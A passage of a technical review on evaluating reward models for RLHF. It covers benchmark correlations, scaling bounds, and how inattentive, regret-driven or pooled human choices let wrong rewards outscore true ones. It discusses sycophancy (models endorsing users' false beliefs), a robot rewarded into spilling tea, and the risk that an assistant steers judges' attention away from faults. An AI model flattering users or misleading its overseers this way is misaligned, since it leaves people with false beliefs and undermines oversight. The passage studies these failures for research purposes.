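Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found a much weaker relationship for individual tastes. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair are good in general, but only one meets a particular user's wishes. They tested six reward models in best-of-16 sampling with a small policy, and a larger language model judged the picks against each user's wishes. The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and the judged results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for both of two earlier benchmarks for personal preferences.

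These numbers don't support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. More pairs can't make up for having so few reward models, although Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. Most of the mismatch comes from one model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, which had the lowest accuracy of the six but the second-best results. Without it, the correlation would be 0.7.

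Better prediction usually requires more data, and the benefits for best-of-N grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that with M comparisons, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K caps how far the policy may move from its original behaviour, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving the policy further than the data support therefore can't raise this limit. The proof treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models, however, generalise to new responses.

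The experimental results still fit the formula well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on $M$ of its comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain from best-of-N, and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

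### Reinforcement learning

Accuracy predicts a policy's performance less well once the policy trains on the reward. Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of their reward models. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 gave worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average on other tests from 54.1 to about 60. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so their results would not show any later decline.

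These similar results hold only if developers built the reward model and the policy from the same trained model. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they were among the best on the benchmark. This happened although Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model trained on different kinds of prompts from those used for PPO also did much worse. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the reward model. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the policy. Low reward variance could explain these failures, but the reward model may also misjudge responses in a style it has not seen.

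Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* have a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, again across six reward models. Without internlm2-1_8b-reward, the correlation would be 0.9. Ma and colleagues trained without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and two of the six policies ended up with a lower average than the untrained one. The results may therefore depend as much on how reliable each reward model remains when optimised without this penalty as on how well it captures personal tastes.

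Reward models with similar accuracy can also lead to opposite results. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models that score about equally well on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case. Its POLAR reward models are trained first to recognise whether two responses come from the same language model, and then on human rankings. They score a response by comparing it with a reference answer. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters perform similarly on preference tests. On science and engineering questions, for example, their accuracies differ by 1.3 percentage points. The table shows the average scores of four policies on 20 benchmarks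 before and after PPO.

| Policy | Before training | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Dou and colleagues say that the larger reward model has a significant advantage in training. The advantage is clear for Llama but only about half a point for two of the policies. Their other comparison, which tested reward models that skipped the first stage of learning, is more consistent. These models remained competitive on preference tests, but the InternLM3 policy trained with them reached only 59.5 with the smaller model and 60.8 with the larger one.

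### Log-likelihood as a predictor

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether held-out log-likelihood itself predicts the results of training. Dou and colleagues come close, finding that the loss of POLAR models on held-out data falls by about 3% each time the number of parameters doubles. But this loss measures how well the models recognise responses from the same source, not how well they predict people's choices, and Dou and colleagues do not compare it with the results of reinforcement learning.

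*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several measures. The researchers used nine reward models to train copies of one language model by direct preference optimisation, and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the results. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the kinds of prompts on which each reward model did worst. They also tested a Brier score, computed from how each reward model ranked 20 language models rather than from single choices, but they did not test log-likelihood.

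This doesn't show that accuracy is a better predictor than log-likelihood, because the training method ignored the size of the gaps between rewards. For each prompt, the reward model ranked 16 responses, and the policy was trained to prefer the top response to another chosen by rank. Two reward models with the same rankings would have produced identical training data, even if their log-likelihoods were very different. A fair test would need reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps affects the policy. Researchers who have already trained policies this way on different reward models could run the test with little extra work, by scoring the reward models on people's choices between responses from the starting policy.

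## When people's choices misstate what they want

Testing reward models on people's choices assumes that the choices reflect what people want. But people overlook things, get tired and favour answers that flatter them, and a learned reward that copies these errors can predict their choices better than the true reward does. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's choices depend on what they want and also on how they judge the options.
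2. A reward's score depends only on how well it predicts the choices.
3. Therefore a reward that includes people's errors of judgement can score higher than the true reward.

Suppose people judge the tea robot from short videos. The true rewards are still 2 for the perfect delivery, 1 for the small spill and 0 for the dropped cup. But the spill is hard to see on screen, and the robot moves more smoothly in that video, so people choose as if the rewards were 1, 1.5 and 0. The table gives one-sided scores for unlimited answers to all three queries, with beta at 1.

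| Reward for A, B, C | Score | Score after refitting beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (true) | −0.70 | −0.64 |
| 1, 1.5, 0 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The true reward gets a slightly lower log-likelihood than a reward that treats all three trajectories alike, and even after refitting beta it still scores below the reward that favours spills. A robot that maximises the highest-scoring reward will spill tea on every trip. Missing comparisons can't explain why the wrong reward scores highest, because the queries cover every pair of trajectories. Differences in reward that no choice reveals can't explain it either.

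### Testing the premises

Some errors in people's choices come from inexperience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study a system that watches someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They assume only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero over time. The system can then learn which option is best for that person, but they prove that no method can guarantee learning how much better it is than the others.

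The claim about the score is true by definition, whatever produced the choices.

A wrong reward can score higher than the correct one only if two further conditions hold. People's errors must be systematic, since the choice model already allows for random ones, and one of the candidate rewards must be able to represent those errors. In Ellis and colleagues' feeding simulation, the candidates differ only in the position of the spoon's goal, so they could reflect a liking for smooth movements only by shifting the goal. A large neural network without such limits can learn almost any systematic error.

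Collecting more answers doesn't help, because it removes only the errors due to chance. In the video example, the spill-favouring reward scores 0.13 higher per answer than the true reward on average. The true reward has about a one in five chance of scoring higher with 10 test answers, but less than a 1% chance with 100. As answers accumulate, maximum-likelihood fitting also approaches the reward values 1, 1.5, 0 (up to a constant), and a posterior concentrates on that reward if it is among the candidates.

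### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a choice model for people who don't look closely at everything. Xing starts from the Bradley-Terry log-odds, beta times the gap, but lets beta vary from query to query and adds a second term:

$$\log\frac{p_Q}{1-p_Q}=\eta_Q+\beta_Q\,\Delta_Q$$

Here $\Delta_Q$ is the true gap, the one the person would see after taking in everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier $\beta_Q$ measures attention. The default $\eta_Q$ is a pull towards one option that does not depend on the true gap. It might come from the option's position on the screen or its format.

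The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of examining the options. Attention in the theory is 1 divided by the cost of information, so people give little attention to differences that are hard to check. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description because the theory implies it only under certain conditions.

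Choices can split almost evenly because the options are close in value or because people barely notice the difference between them. Suppose a robot makes two tea deliveries that differ slightly in how full the cup is. The reward gap is 0.1, people give it full attention, and 52.5% pick the better delivery. In another pair, the robot stirs one of the teas with a dirty spoon, which is visible only for an instant. The reward gap is 10 but attention is 0.01, so again 52.5% pick the better delivery. A Bradley-Terry fit with beta set to 1 gives a reward gap of 0.1 in both cases.

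For either pair, a bound in Xing's paper implies that it takes at least 325 answers to tell which option is better with at most a 5% chance of error. Even then, the answers would not show how much better it is. Xing worries most about hidden differences, because people miss faults such as a fluent but subtly misleading response from a language model.

### When no single reward fits

Xing gives a test of whether any reward can reproduce a set of choice probabilities. The test takes a loop of options, such as A to B to C and back to A, and adds up the log-odds of choosing each option over the next. A single reward fits all the probabilities exactly if and only if this sum is zero for every loop. For the kitchen rewards with ordinary Bradley-Terry choices, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

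Data can pass the test and still lead to the wrong reward. They pass when people give every pair equal attention, because that only rescales the reward. They also pass when the defaults belong to the options. In the video example, the perfect delivery has a default of −1 and the small spill has a default of 0.5, and a reward function with values 1, 1.5 and 0 fits every choice perfectly.

The test usually fails when attention differs between pairs. Xing's example happens to use the kitchen rewards 2, 1 and 0. It has no defaults, and its one free parameter is 0.4 in the table.

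| Query | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Share picking the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right on every query. But the loop adds up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, not 0, so no reward fits exactly. If each query comes up equally often, the best-fitting reward is 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B above A. This reward scores −0.61, while the true reward scores −0.69, or −0.64 after refitting beta.

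B comes first because a maximum-likelihood fit matches how often each option wins overall. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. The result therefore also depends on how often each question is asked. If "A or B" were asked 1.5 times as often as each of the other questions, the fit would put A first.

### Pooling people who want different things

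Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry learning always produces this ranking by average win rate if every pair comes up equally often and the fit can give each option any reward. This is the ranking given by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to the others. The theorem covers anything that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, including who gave each answer.

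They also give an example with three options in which everyone judges perfectly. Option A is worth 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option B is worth 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and option C is worth 2 for everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. Sixty percent of people prefer A to both B and C, and 90% prefer B to C, so the majority preferences match the order of the averages, but the learned reward still ranks B first.

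These choice shares are almost the same as those in Xing's example, but they come from a difference in tastes rather than uneven attention. A researcher can't tell from the shares alone which of the two caused them.

Pooling people's choices also loses information about how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The learned reward therefore favours leaving it out, although the information matters enormously to a minority.

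Unlimited data can't correct this. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so B is worse on average. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so no method that uses only their choices can distinguish them.

Whether the average is the right target is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that, even when people disagree, the learned reward still ranks the options by their averages under mild conditions if individual departures from the average are independent of each other and follow the same distribution for every option.

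### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the loop test to 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties (31% of the votes) and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. The part of the log-odds that no single score per model can fit made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Random variation also produces some misfit, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which one score per model determined the true odds. The misfit averaged 2.5% in these simulations and exceeded 3.5% in one in 20 of them, so the observed 4.2% was larger than random variation would usually produce (p = 0.008).

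A single score per model therefore does not fully explain the votes, but it comes very close. After a rough correction for noise, the misfit is only about 0.0013 bits per vote. By Pinsker's inequality, the predicted vote shares are then off by at most about 2 percentage points on average. The evidence of misfit also weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side.

Xing acknowledges that pooling votes across many voters and prompts could produce the misfit even if every voter paid attention. The close fit is also not evidence that the scores match what voters would want on reflection. If voters simply liked long answers and each model had its own default length, every loop would still add up to zero, and the test would not detect the bias.

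### Agreeing with the user

Language models often show sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this to the choices of the people who rate responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They take pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake, and measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best-fitting reward is higher for agreeing responses by this amount on average. A reward that put truth first would predict the raters' choices less well.

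When the model doesn't fit, the bias in the choices and the bias in the reward can point in opposite directions. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example of four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Share of responses | Chosen over c | Chosen over d | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | 41.4% | 12.6% | −0.274 |
| b (agrees) | 50% | 35.6% | 98.0% | 0.024 |
| c (corrects) | 30% | – | 5.6% | 0.145 |
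| d (corrects) | 10% | 94.4% | – | −0.281 |

The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, yet the best-fitting reward is slightly lower on average for agreeing responses. This reversal is less surprising given that most of the measured bias comes from the single pair b and d, and agreeing responses win only 48% of the mixed comparisons. The misfit happens to favour the truth here, but if we swapped the labels "agrees" and "corrects", the same numbers would mean that the raters' log-odds favour correction while the fitted reward favours agreement.

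Shapira and colleagues also tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each prompt containing a user's belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that put factual accuracy first. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the rest. They used different instructions to generate the two sets of responses, so some of the difference in reward may reflect style.

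One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that endorse a false belief, just large enough that training does not increase agreement with such beliefs. If the original reward was the best possible predictor of the raters' choices, this correction must lower its log-likelihood score, so a developer who relied on the score would reject the correction.

### Choices that follow regret

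In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues question the assumption that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. Suppose the tea robot loses 1 point for every second until it reaches the table. In one two-second clip it walks towards the table, and in another it walks away. Both clips total −2, so the usual choice model predicts even odds, but most people would pick the first.

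Their alternative is that people compare regret, here meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\textstyle\sum_{\sigma} r+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward still available from situation s. Walking away from the table has a high regret because it leaves the robot worse placed.

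The researchers taught people a delivery game in which every event had a dollar value, then asked them to choose between short clips. The data contain 1,812 choices by 50 people. The researchers knew the true reward because they had set the values. With its scale refitted, the true reward gave a log-likelihood of −0.62 per choice assuming people add up rewards, and −0.57 assuming they compare regret.

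This is a real case of another reward outscoring the true one, although Knox and colleagues do not describe it that way. The negative of a clip's regret is the sum of $r+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$ over its steps. If we treat this per-step quantity as the reward, the usual choice model makes exactly the same predictions as the regret model. This reward therefore scores −0.57, while the true reward scores −0.62. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of confusing the two.

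In the delivery game, the confusion doesn't change the best policy, because the extra terms are potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential. A wrong reward can therefore score higher in the comparison without making the robot behave any worse. We can't tell from the difference in score whether the error is harmless, as it is here, or harmful, like the liking for spills.

Using the wrong choice model still tends to produce worse policies when there are few choices to learn from. Both models led to near-optimal policies when they learned from about 180 choices or more, but with 18 to 90 choices the regret model did so more often. The researchers also collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the usual model's results. Without that batch, the usual model produced policies that did worse than random behaviour.

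### Modelling the errors

The natural fix is to use a choice model that includes the errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that this can work even when the model is only roughly right. In simulated environments, treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy made the inferred reward much worse. Assuming short-sightedness gave much better results, even when the assumed form was wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a more general approach, in which the reward model gives each response a range of values instead of a single number. They trained it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which. They then tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the prompts. One version of the new model did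 so on only 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, which penalises answers that one group of raters would reject. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell slightly, from 68% to 66%.

However, a very flexible choice model makes the score useless. Xing proves that any reward, combined with any levels of attention, fits any set of choice probabilities perfectly if the defaults are free to vary. The defaults simply make up the difference:

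$$\eta_Q=\log\frac{p_Q}{1-p_Q}-\beta_Q\,\Delta_Q$$

Even the reward 0, 1, 2, which ranks a dropped cup highest, can then reach the best possible score. If the model rules out defaults but lets attention vary freely, every reward that ranks each pair the way the majority does can still fit perfectly. A richer model therefore helps only if researchers know something about people's errors in advance or collect other evidence about them.

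The design of a study can sometimes remove a bias in people's choices. If people tend to choose whichever option they see first, researchers can show each pair in both orders and average the log-odds, which cancels the effect. No similar method removes a tendency to choose smooth movements, because smoothness is a property of the trajectory itself.

### Evidence beyond the choice

Response time might provide such evidence. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the gap between the two bars' distances from the target was known on every trial. A choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time gave 0.035 bits about the size. Answers took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for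 the largest gap.

In the same data, a given gap changed the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as for a whole step in quality. Xing notes that people may also look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it.

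So response times can help separate small gaps from large ones. The experiment varied the size of the differences but not how well they were hidden, so it doesn't show that response times would reveal a dirty spoon. Someone who never notices the spoon may answer slowly, as if the two teas were equally good, or quickly, as if the choice were obvious.

### Better-informed judges

Xing's model also gives a reason to help people see what matters. When attention is low, the number of answers needed to tell which option is better is inversely proportional to the square of attention. If a slow-motion replay raised attention to the dirty spoon from 0.01 to 0.1, the minimum number of answers would drop from 325 to 4. Xing sees raising attention as a target for research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways to help people judge the work of systems more capable than themselves, such as having two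 systems debate in front of a human judge. But an assistant could also mislead people by drawing their attention to some faults and away from others.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They have not tested this, but developers could test it by giving the same responses to independent raters.

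### When the choice model is nearly right

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of human behaviour. Improving that model would then reliably improve the learned reward.

Some such assumptions are necessary. Under the Bradley-Terry model with beta at 1, a choice probability of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6, and one of 99.9% implies a gap of 6.9. An error of less than one percentage point in the predicted probability can therefore change the gap by 2.3. The gap is much less sensitive to such errors away from the extremes. Suppose all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the true reward predicts every choice probability to within 5 percentage points. An inequality that Shapira and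 colleagues use then implies that a reward that matches the choice probabilities exactly has gaps within 0.56 of the true ones.

This would not have helped in the video example, where the true reward's prediction for the perfect delivery against the small spill is off by 35 points. To check whether a choice model is nearly right, researchers have to compare its predictions under the true reward with what people choose. Knox and colleagues could do this because they had taught people the reward. When the true reward is unknown, researchers can't tell from choices alone whether the guarantee applies.

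### What simulated people cannot reveal

Much of the evidence for the prediction score comes from simulated people. In Ellis and colleagues' experiments, for example, the simulated answers follow the choice model used for scoring. Such answers contain none of the systematic misjudgments that cause the failure, so the true reward has the highest expected one-sided score.

The next table shows how much the scores for the three kitchen queries, with beta at 1, depend on where the answers come from.

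| Source of the answers | True reward (2, 1, 0) | Spill-favouring reward (1, 1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Bradley-Terry chooser | −0.51 | −0.63 |
| People who misjudge the videos | −0.70 | −0.57 |

A researcher who ran only the simulation would conclude that the score identifies the better reward. More simulated answers or test queries would strengthen that conclusion. Random mistakes like those in Zhou and Biyik's simulated answers would not correct it, because the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for them.

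Knox and colleagues' simulations have the same limit. They compared the two choice models by training each on answers it had generated. The results showed that regret-based answers are more useful to a learner, but only the 1,812 human choices could show which model describes people better.

Simulations can still test how well a method handles errors if the simulated answers come from a different choice model than the one used for scoring. A researcher could simulate people who miss small spills, pay uneven attention or prefer to be agreed with, and check whether the true reward still scores highest. But this covers only the errors that researchers have thought of. To test the method on other errors, they need real people whose objective is known independently of their choices, as in the delivery game.
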